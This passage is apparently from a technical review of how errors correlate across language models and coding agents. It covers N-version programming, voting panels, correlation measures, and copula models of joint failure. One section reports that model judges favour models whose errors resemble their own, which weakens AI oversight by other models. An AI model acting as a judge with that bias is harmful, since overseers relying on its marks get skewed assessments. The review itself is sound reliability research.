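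The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Programs should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees, that circle is larger than necessary, and the program can wrongly report that the points don't fit. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible confounder, so the experiment can't show whether this geometry is hard for any model or the models learned the same bad solution.

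Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The vote failed 130.99 times on average, compared with 387.44 for a single program. No set failed more than 419 times, and 68% of sets never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

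Much of the gain comes from the one bad program, though. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the mistake that causes the 419 failures. In that case, 5,406 of the possible sets contain at least two of the 18, so the wrong answer gets a majority. If each of those sets fails 419 times, the average over all sets is 130.96, almost exactly the published number. If the worst program is one of the 18, leaving it out lowers the average to 173 for single programs and about 123 for votes, so voting reduces failures by less than a third.

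Voting was good at removing the rare bad program, but it didn't help with the common mistake once two programs had it. More testing would also have caught the bad program. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. But the common mistake affects only about one input in 2,400, so a program with it passes 200 tests 92% of the time.

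### Pairs of human and machine programs

Two studies from July 2026 tested code from language models on more problems. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) took three problems from a programming contest site, collected solutions that people wrote before language models were common, and had 14 models write up to 24,800 programs for each problem. They then formed failover pairs and divided the average failure rate of single programs, p, by that of pairs. If programs failed independently, this ratio would be 1/p.

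The ratio depends heavily on p, so Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs step by step and compared groups with the same average failure rate. The table gives their ratios for two of the problems: finding the longest sequence produced by a simple arithmetic rule, and deciding whether one number divides the factorial of another (Factovisors).

| Pair | Sequence problem, p = 1 in 10,000 | Factovisors, p = 1 in 100,000 |
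|---|---|---|
| Two programs by people | 168 | 212 |
| Two programs by language models | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

When programs are this reliable, even a tiny correlation removes most of the benefit. The ratio of 168 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006 under the formula for failover pairs.

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, as Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts for processes with different hard inputs. Almeida and colleagues had enough programs to measure the difficulty of each input for each group, which Littlewood and colleagues had thought nearly impossible in practice. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs for the sequence problem, programs by people failed about 43% of the time and programs by commercial language models about 2.5%. The same inputs were hard for programs by people and programs by the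 smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. So code from a language model can come from a quite different process than code from a person, depending on the model.

Some of the reported ratios are too good to take literally. Pairs of C++ and Java programs written by language models reached 44,378 on the sequence problem, at a failure rate where independence would give 20,000. Pairs of human programs and programs by the smaller models reached 2.9 million, where independence would give 100,000. In such groups, nearly all programs are perfect, so the ratio depends on whether the few faulty ones happen to fail on the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues call the 2.9 million deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability comes from the human program.

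With all the valid programs included instead of just the most reliable ones, pairing a person's program with a model's gave an improvement of about 2.3-fold on the sequence problem and 15-fold on Factovisors. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, made two model-written programs less alike in their failures but didn't improve the mixed pairs.

These results are a reason for a hospital to keep a fallback that uses no foundation model, since the fallback may fail on different inputs. The evidence is indirect, however, because writing short contest programs is very different from triage.

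### Votes among programs from twelve models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and checked the rest on ten ordinary inputs per problem and about twenty extreme ones, such as the largest input allowed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

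Part of this is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues calculated independent failures as if all inputs of a kind were equally hard, so any variation in difficulty appears as correlation. Their comparison of votes within one model and across several is more useful to a buyer. On average, 88% of single programs passed every test. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. To judge these gains, the researchers divided them by the gain that independent failures would have brought.

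| What the three programs in the vote have in common | Share of the possible gain, if the same | Share of the possible gain, if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the language or the prompt. The effect also depended on which models were combined. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in votes of three. Some pairs of weak models gained little, and one got worse in votes of five.

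The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. So a buyer who sees two models fail on different test inputs can't be sure that their weaknesses differ, because other inputs might make them fail together.

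All twelve models were small or old by late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The stronger models in the study failed in ways less similar to the others, but each still tended to repeat its own mistakes.

### Does redundancy still pay?

All these experiments contradict independence, but researchers have drawn different conclusions from them. Knight and Leveson advised engineers to put off using N-version programming where lives are at stake until more evidence was available. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. The usual target for civil aircraft flight controls is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

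Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, drew the opposite lesson, that several diverse versions running in parallel are far more reliable than the best single version engineers can build, and worth the money when failure is expensive. The 1986 data support part of this. According to Littlewood and colleagues, votes among three of the students' programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. That is a worthwhile improvement, though it would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently.

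But these are comparisons with an average version, and some of the 1986 votes were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. A redundant system can be more reliable than the average version without being more reliable than the best one, so its value depends on whether the buyer can tell in advance which version is best. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

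In the experiment with coding agents, OpenAI's Codex wrote eleven of the programs that passed the acceptance tests, and none of those failed on any of the million inputs. Someone who knew this beforehand could have used one Codex program and skipped the vote. But nobody could have learned this from 200 tests, because most programs with the geometric mistake pass them too.

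## How strongly the errors of current models are correlated

Since 2025, several research groups have given many models the same benchmark questions (test questions with known answers) and compared their mistakes. Most of the average correlations they report are between 0.25 and 0.6. If two models each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures have a correlation in that range, a failover pair fails 1.6 to 3.5 times less often than a single model, compared with 20 times less often if the failures were independent. However, the studies use different measures, and some of their figures can't be used in the formula for failover pairs.

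### What the measures count and what they leave out

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 60 questions, and on 45 of those they choose the same wrong option.

The phi coefficient is the r in the formula for failover pairs. Here it is (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.56. Phi doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models gave, so it would still be 0.56 if they never chose the same wrong option. This doesn't matter for a failover pair, but it does for a hospital that has a person check every disagreement. Unequal failure rates limit how high phi can be, so *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also reports phi as a share of the highest value the failure rates allow.

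A second measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is 45/60 = 75% in the example. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The measure doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only two questions in 1,000 would make a good failover pair, but they score 100% if they choose the same wrong option both times.

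Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes account of both, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the models give the same answer on the 860 questions that both get right and on 45 that both get wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.905. Independent models with the same accuracy that spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options would have an expected agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 0.813. CAPA is therefore 0.49, and it would fall to 0.25 if the two models' wrong answers never matched. If the models output a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of the top choice. Two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two options then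 count as similar even if their top choices differ.

A buyer can't put CAPA into the formula for the joint failure rate. CAPA also rises if a question has one wrong option that every model tends to pick, because the expected agreement is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options.

The effective number of models describes a whole set instead of a pair. By the portfolio formula, the average result of k equally correlated models has a variance of [1 + (k − 1)r]/k times that of one model. For n independent models the factor is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

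effective number of models = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent models is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391 = 2.56. Since this number describes the variance of an average, it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong or how often all nine models fail together.

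### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering over 350 models. Much of its data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

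Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how two models' shared traits affect how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Having the same vendor added 2.2 percentage points to this rate on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was 13.5 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. By the HELM estimates, a buyer who replaced two average models from one vendor with two strong models from different vendors could expect fewer mistakes, but when both models were wrong, they would more often give the same wrong answer.

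Whether two models will make the same mistakes can't always be predicted from who sells them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects.

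A model is also a worse reviewer of models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. With accuracy held fixed, the partial correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the higher marks.

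### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured phi for nine models from seven vendors, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The models disagreed with that label on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

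The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges among the nine was 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others.

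When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on a task in which the judges chose the better of two responses. The effective number stayed between 1.99 and 2.48. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed it. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

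Kohli also tested Markowitz's method directly by computing voting weights from the matrix of error correlations, as an investor would to minimise variance, and applying them to items not used to set the weights. The table compares the results.

| Task | Majority vote | Markowitz weights | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
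| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The weights closed 20.6% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges on the last task but made the panel worse on the task before it, and Kohli considers them too unstable to rely on. Two steadier methods, one of which weighted the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap on any task. Weights can reduce the influence of judges that repeat each other's errors, but they can't supply a correct answer that almost no judge gave.

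### Other tasks

A July 2026 labelling study found a similar effective number, but voting helped much more. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to check product details, such as whether a shop's description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Each model was given three different prompts, making 21 judges. The average correlation was 0.36, so the effective number was about 2.6. Yet the full panel was right on 95.2% of products, while the best single judge was right on 92.1%.

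Part of that advantage comes from how the researchers set the correct labels. They accepted 88.9% of the original labels without review because the panel's majority agreed with them, so any mistake the majority shared with the original label counted as correct. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 12. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that these hidden mistakes amount to about 2% of all products, so the panel's real failure rate is closer to 7% than 5%.

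The correlations are even higher for numerical answers, where the portfolio formula applies directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that level, averaging thirty models reduces error no more than averaging 1.65 independent ones would.

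In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.18 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters. But an event that nobody could foresee makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation would remain no matter how different the models were.

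On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so they rarely all failed on the same question, even though those that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

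### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and all of them give the same answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in well-known benchmarks reappear unchanged in later ones built from them. One of the source benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues used. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) concluded that much of the apparent error by language models in tests of word meaning was error in the key. The last round of corrections to the key raised the language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points without any change in their answers.

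How much correlation would this create? Let m be the share of questions with a wrong key, and assume that all models count as failing on those. If the models fail independently and equally often on the rest, and p is the failure rate that the tester measures, then

r = m(1 − p) / ((1 − m)p)

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, and the models share no weakness but actually fail on 5% of the others. The measured failure rate is then 6.9% and r is 0.28. If the models fail on 30% of the others, r is only 0.04. Errors in the key therefore raise the measured correlation most for reliable models. If a hospital measures a failure rate of 1% and half of those failures come from errors in the key, those errors alone produce a correlation of about 0.5.

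Kohli's judges failed far more often, on 32.5% of items on average. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, so m can't exceed 5.1%. Even if the key was wrong on all of those items, the formula would give a correlation of 0.11, much less than the 0.391 that Kohli measured.

Ambiguity explains somewhat more of the correlation. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" answer. But restricting the analysis to the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed raised the effective number of judges only from 2.18 to 2.67. The higher figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30, so roughly three quarters of the correlation remains when the right answer is fairly clear.

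The correlations also persist on benchmarks with more accurate answer keys. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims from several datasets. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.28 on the dataset with almost no labelling errors and 0.24 on the one with the most. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover different subjects, but if wrong answer keys caused most of the correlation, we would expect it to be higher on the dataset with more labelling errors.

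Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors look more similar than they are, because some models favour a particular answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that, after accounting for overall skill, letter preference caused the largest pattern in their errors. That pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain much of the correlation between the models a hospital would rent.

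Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of their apparent failures, and good models agree on those questions because they give the correct answer. Repeating the comparisons of Kim and Goel with corrected keys would show how much of the trend is real.

### Predicting shared mistakes from how models write

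A buyer could avoid answer keys if some other property of two models predicted their shared mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, tests whether the way models write predicts those mistakes. In September 2026 they compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks.

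Their measure relies on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two responses, and C(xy) is the compressed length of both joined together,

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance between them is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.7. This distance also depends on how long the responses are and which characters they use, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, computed the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the writing.

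They then had the models take ten benchmarks, five times each, and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Unlike CAPA, their correction for chance accounts for how likely models were to choose each wrong answer, which they estimated from the other 36 models. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with accuracy and difference in meaning held fixed. The average partial rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12).

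Semantic distance, a measure of how much two models' responses differ in meaning, didn't predict fewer shared mistakes. Its correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.02 with accuracy held fixed. It was +0.16 with the compression measure held fixed as well, so pairs that differed more in meaning shared slightly more wrong answers. Two models can apparently express different ideas in a chat and still make the same mistakes on a test.

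A partial correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, and the correlation shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used better software to measure meaning. The compression measure might help a buyer shortlist sets of models, but it can't replace testing them on the buyer's own workload.

### Likely causes

The most obvious explanation for shared errors is overlapping training data. Vendors collect much of their text from the same public sources, which could leave many models with the same misconceptions and missing facts. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more often, which fits this explanation, but such models also share training methods and staff. Tieman and Markou suspect that vendors' data have become more alike, but they offer this only as an intuition. None of these studies ran a proper test, which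 would train otherwise identical models on different text.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, called distillation, which could pass on mistakes directly. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 are consistent with one model being derived from the other or both coming from a common source, but they don't prove it. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so distillation between companies could explain their trend, but distillation within a company can't.

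There is a little more evidence about post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and it doesn't show which part of post-training makes the errors more alike.

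Shared benchmarks might contribute to correlated errors if developers tune their models to the same public tests, or if test questions leak into the training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* checked for leaks by leaving out suspect questions. The average correlation changed only from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaked questions were not the cause there. These studies have no direct evidence on whether tuning to the same tests makes models fail alike on other inputs.

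Finally, part of the correlation may come from questions that are hard for any model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Kohli tested one version of this idea by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of only 0.06. But a question that people find clear can still be hard for models, so the test probably understates the role of difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

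### How much a different vendor helps

Three of the studies can be used to compare models from the same vendor or family with models from different ones. For each correlation, the table also gives the implied joint failure rate of two models that each fail on 5% of inputs.

| Study | More closely related pair | Correlation, related pair | Correlation, different vendors or families | Both fail, related pair | Both fail, different vendors or families |
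|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Two models from one vendor | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Two models from one family | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model with two prompts | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.8% | 1.9% |

On these figures, replacing a sibling model with one from another vendor lowers the joint failure rate by a tenth to a quarter. Replacing a second prompt with a second vendor's model lowers it by about a third. The 0.53 that Scarinci and colleagues report as a correlation within families doesn't apply to siblings, such as a vendor's large and small models, because each family in their study was a single model. All these calculations assume that the correlations would be the same at a failure rate of 5%, but Kohli's models failed on about a third of items.

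The benefit can be smaller, because a model from another vendor may also be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal numbers rather than its written answers. With one type of probe, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%, even though their errors were less correlated (0.35 compared with 0.42). Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Among the other three families, pairing models from different families reduced joint errors by at most about one percentage point.

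In the estimation test with 15 small models, pairs from the same family were not detectably more correlated than other pairs. Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each of the seven vendors. Its effective number was 1.93, compared with 2.18 for the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

A different architecture seems to help about as much as a different vendor. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, models with different architectures agreed 7.6 percentage points less often when both were wrong. But two models of average accuracy that differed in both vendor and architecture still chose the same wrong option in about 40% of such cases, three times as often as expected by chance. Most current language models are transformers, and Goel and colleagues found that even switching to Mamba, a quite different architecture, may not make errors more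 diverse.

The choice of a particular pair matters much more. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Gemini and Claude pair was the most correlated of the 36 possible pairs, even though the two models come from different companies. All three models failed on 32% or 33% of items, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gap. If two models each failed on 5% of inputs, both would fail together on 1.0% of inputs at the lower correlation and 3.1% at the higher one.

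## Why pairwise correlations do not reveal how often every model fails

The failure rates of two models and the correlation between their failures determine how often both fail on the same input. With three or more models, failure rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. One set of models might never all fail on the same input, while another set with the same failure rates and correlations does so on one input in 47.

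Markowitz needed only pairwise covariances because he measured risk by variance. Squaring a sum of deviations gives only products of two deviations, so an investor who knows every covariance can calculate the variance of any portfolio. The rate at which three models all fail together is the average of a product of three failure scores, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a table of pairwise correlations doesn't include that average.

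### Two sets of models with the same correlations

Suppose three models each fail on 5% of inputs, and each pair's failures have a correlation of 0.4. The formula for failover pairs gives a joint failure rate of 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.15% for every pair.

Let t be the share of inputs on which all three models fail. Each pair fails while the third model succeeds on 2.15% − t of inputs, so exactly two models fail on three times that share, or 6.45% − 3t. Each model fails alone on 5% − 2 × 2.15% + t = 0.7% + t. None of these shares can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 2.15%. The table shows both extremes for 10,000 inputs.

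| Models that fail | If all three never fail together (t = 0) | If all three fail whenever two do (t = 2.15%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,145 | 8,930 |
| Exactly one | 210 | 855 |
| Exactly two | 645 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 215 |

The number of failing models has the same variance in both columns, so the two sets are equally risky under Markowitz's method. But a system with two backups, which fails only if all three models fail, never fails in the left column and fails on 2.15% of inputs in the right column. In the right column, the second backup prevents no failures that the first doesn't already prevent.

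A majority vote does better in the right column. It fails whenever at least two models fail, which happens on 6.45% − 2t of inputs. Its failure rate is therefore 6.45% in the left column, which is worse than a single model's, and 2.15% in the right column.

Models can fail dependently even when every pair has zero correlation. Chen presents this as a classical result in probability and proves it with three models that each fail half the time. Every pair fails together on a quarter of inputs, exactly as independent models would, but all three can fail together on none of the inputs or on a quarter of them. For three models that each fail on 5% of inputs, zero correlation allows a joint failure rate of up to 0.25%, twenty times the 0.0125% expected under independence. Specifying how often each combination of ten models fails takes 1,023 numbers, and the failure rates and pairwise correlations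 supply only 55.

High correlations do guarantee some joint failure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three models from different vendors as judges of other models' answers. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge fails on 8% of cases and every pair has a correlation of 0.56, two judges fail together on 4.8% of cases. That is 7.4 times the independent rate, so the paper's figure of 7.7 seems to describe pairs. All three judges must then fail together on at least 2 × 4.8% − 8%, or about 1.5% of cases, and at most 4.8%.

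### Inputs that defeat every model

The simplest way for a whole set to fail together is a common shock, an event or input that makes every model fail at once. Suppose 3% of inputs defeat every model, and each model fails independently on 7% of the rest. Then

- each model fails on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07 = 9.79% of inputs
- two models both fail on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07² = 3.48%
- the correlation is (0.0348 − 0.0979²)/(0.0979 × 0.9021), or about 0.285.

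Suppose every model fails on the same 3% of inputs and fails independently on 7% of the rest. The pairwise correlation is then 0.285, near the low end of what researchers have measured. But three models all fail on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07³ = 3.03% of inputs, and ten models all fail on 3.00%. Adding models helps only with the other 97% of inputs.

In Eckhardt and Lee's theory of difficulty, each input has a probability d that a model fails on it, and the models fail independently once the input is fixed. All n models therefore fail on that input with probability dⁿ, and the joint failure rate is the average of dⁿ over the workload. Failure rates and pairwise correlations give only the averages of d and d², which generally do not determine the joint failure rate of three or more models. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero unless d is exactly 1, so the joint failure rate approaches the share of the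 workload on which every model is certain to fail.

A shared habit can have nearly the same effect. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the correct labels were. Adding a tenth judge with the same habit would not have helped much on those pairs.

### Filling the gap with a Gaussian copula

A buyer with only pairwise data can still estimate the joint failure rate by assuming how failures cluster. One way to do this is with a copula, a formula that joins separate failure rates into one joint distribution. The Gaussian copula gives each model a hidden score on each input:

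score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × own noise

U measures how easy the input is for all the models, and each model's noise is independent of everything else. U, the noise and the score each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two models' scores have correlation ρ. A model fails when its score falls below a threshold, which is −1.645 for a failure rate of 5%. The analyst then chooses ρ so that pairs of models fail together as often as they do in the data.

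For the three models that each fail on 5% of inputs, ρ must be about 0.74 to give each pair an error correlation of 0.4. Under the copula, all three then fail together on 1.34% of inputs, and a majority vote fails on 3.78%. Both figures lie within the possible ranges, but they depend on the assumption of a bell curve. A different copula could match every pair equally well and give different failure rates.

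Under a Gaussian copula, the probability that every model fails approaches zero as the set grows. Each model's own noise gives it some chance of succeeding on even the hardest input, so d is never exactly 1. The table compares the common-shock example with a Gaussian copula that has the same failure rate, 9.79%, and the same error correlation, 0.285. Matching both values requires a ρ of about 0.55.

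| Number of models | All fail, common shock | All fail, Gaussian copula | Common-shock rate divided by copula rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.48% | 3.48% | 1 |
| 3 | 3.03% | 1.81% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.00% | 0.78% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.00% | 0.25% | 12 |
| 50 | 3.00% | 0.02% | 140 |

On an input where U is two standard deviations below average, each model fails 61% of the time under this copula, but ten models all fail only 0.8% of the time. If common shocks exist and the buyer uses a Gaussian copula, the estimate of how often every model fails gets worse with each model added.

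Tail dependence, a related property of copulas, is the chance that a second model fails when the first has failed, in the limit as both models' failure rates approach zero. For a Gaussian copula with ρ below 1, this limit is zero. With ρ at 0.74, the second model fails on 43% of the first model's failures if each fails on 5% of inputs, but on only about 20% if each fails on 0.1%. The Clayton copula is an alternative for which the limit is above zero.

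But even under a Clayton copula, which has positive tail dependence, the joint failure rate also shrinks towards zero as the set of models grows, only more slowly. Chen therefore concludes that pairwise correlations miss common shocks, not tail dependence as such.

### Credit portfolios before 2008

Banks faced the same problem when they pooled mortgages and other loans and sold the pool in slices. The riskiest slice absorbed the first losses, and the safest slice lost money only if an unusually large share of borrowers defaulted together. Its value therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together, much as the value of backup models depends on how likely they are to fail together. Many banks priced these slices with the Gaussian copula that David Li had proposed for credit risk in *On Default Correlation* (2000), often assuming the same correlation for every pair of borrowers.

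That copula made losses large enough to reach the safest slices look extremely unlikely. When house prices fell across the United States, many borrowers struggled to repay for the same reason, and some slices with top credit ratings lost much of their value. The copula was only one cause of these losses. Lenders had also made many bad loans, and rating agencies had underestimated their risk.

Traders had earlier seen a symptom of the problem when they used the formula to reproduce market prices. They had to enter a higher correlation for the safe slices of a pool than for the middle ones, although the borrowers were the same, so no single number described both ordinary and extreme losses. Chen found a similar mismatch among AI models. Pairs of models implied a ρ of 0.78, but the formula reproduced how often all of them failed only when ρ was set to 0.89.

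The parallel is weaker for a buyer with only a few models, because the copula's error grows with the number of members and a loan pool can contain hundreds or thousands of borrowers. In the common-shock example, the copula understates the probability that all three models fail by a factor of 1.7, which matters but is much smaller than the factor of 140 for fifty models.

### Joint failures among 67 models

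In June 2026, Chen published measurements for 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. All 67 models answered incorrectly on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula with one average correlation predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of problems. Chen ran similar tests on harder mathematics, programming problems and science questions.

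| Test | Models | Questions | Questions all models failed | 95% interval for the joint failure rate | Predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% | 2.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3% to 7.3% | about 0.5% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% | about 2.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% to 3% | – |

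On MATH-Hard, all 67 models failed together 8.3 times as often as predicted, but Chen warns against reading this as stronger joint failure. The models failed together slightly less often on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500. The ratio is larger on MATH-Hard because the models' average ρ was lower, 0.69 instead of 0.78, which made the predicted rate very small. With a ρ of 0.78, the ratio would be 3.3.

The last row shows that not every kind of test produces failures shared by a whole set of models. On multiple-choice questions, one lucky guess among 52 models is enough to prevent a joint failure. Joint failures returned when Chen asked some of the same questions without answer options.

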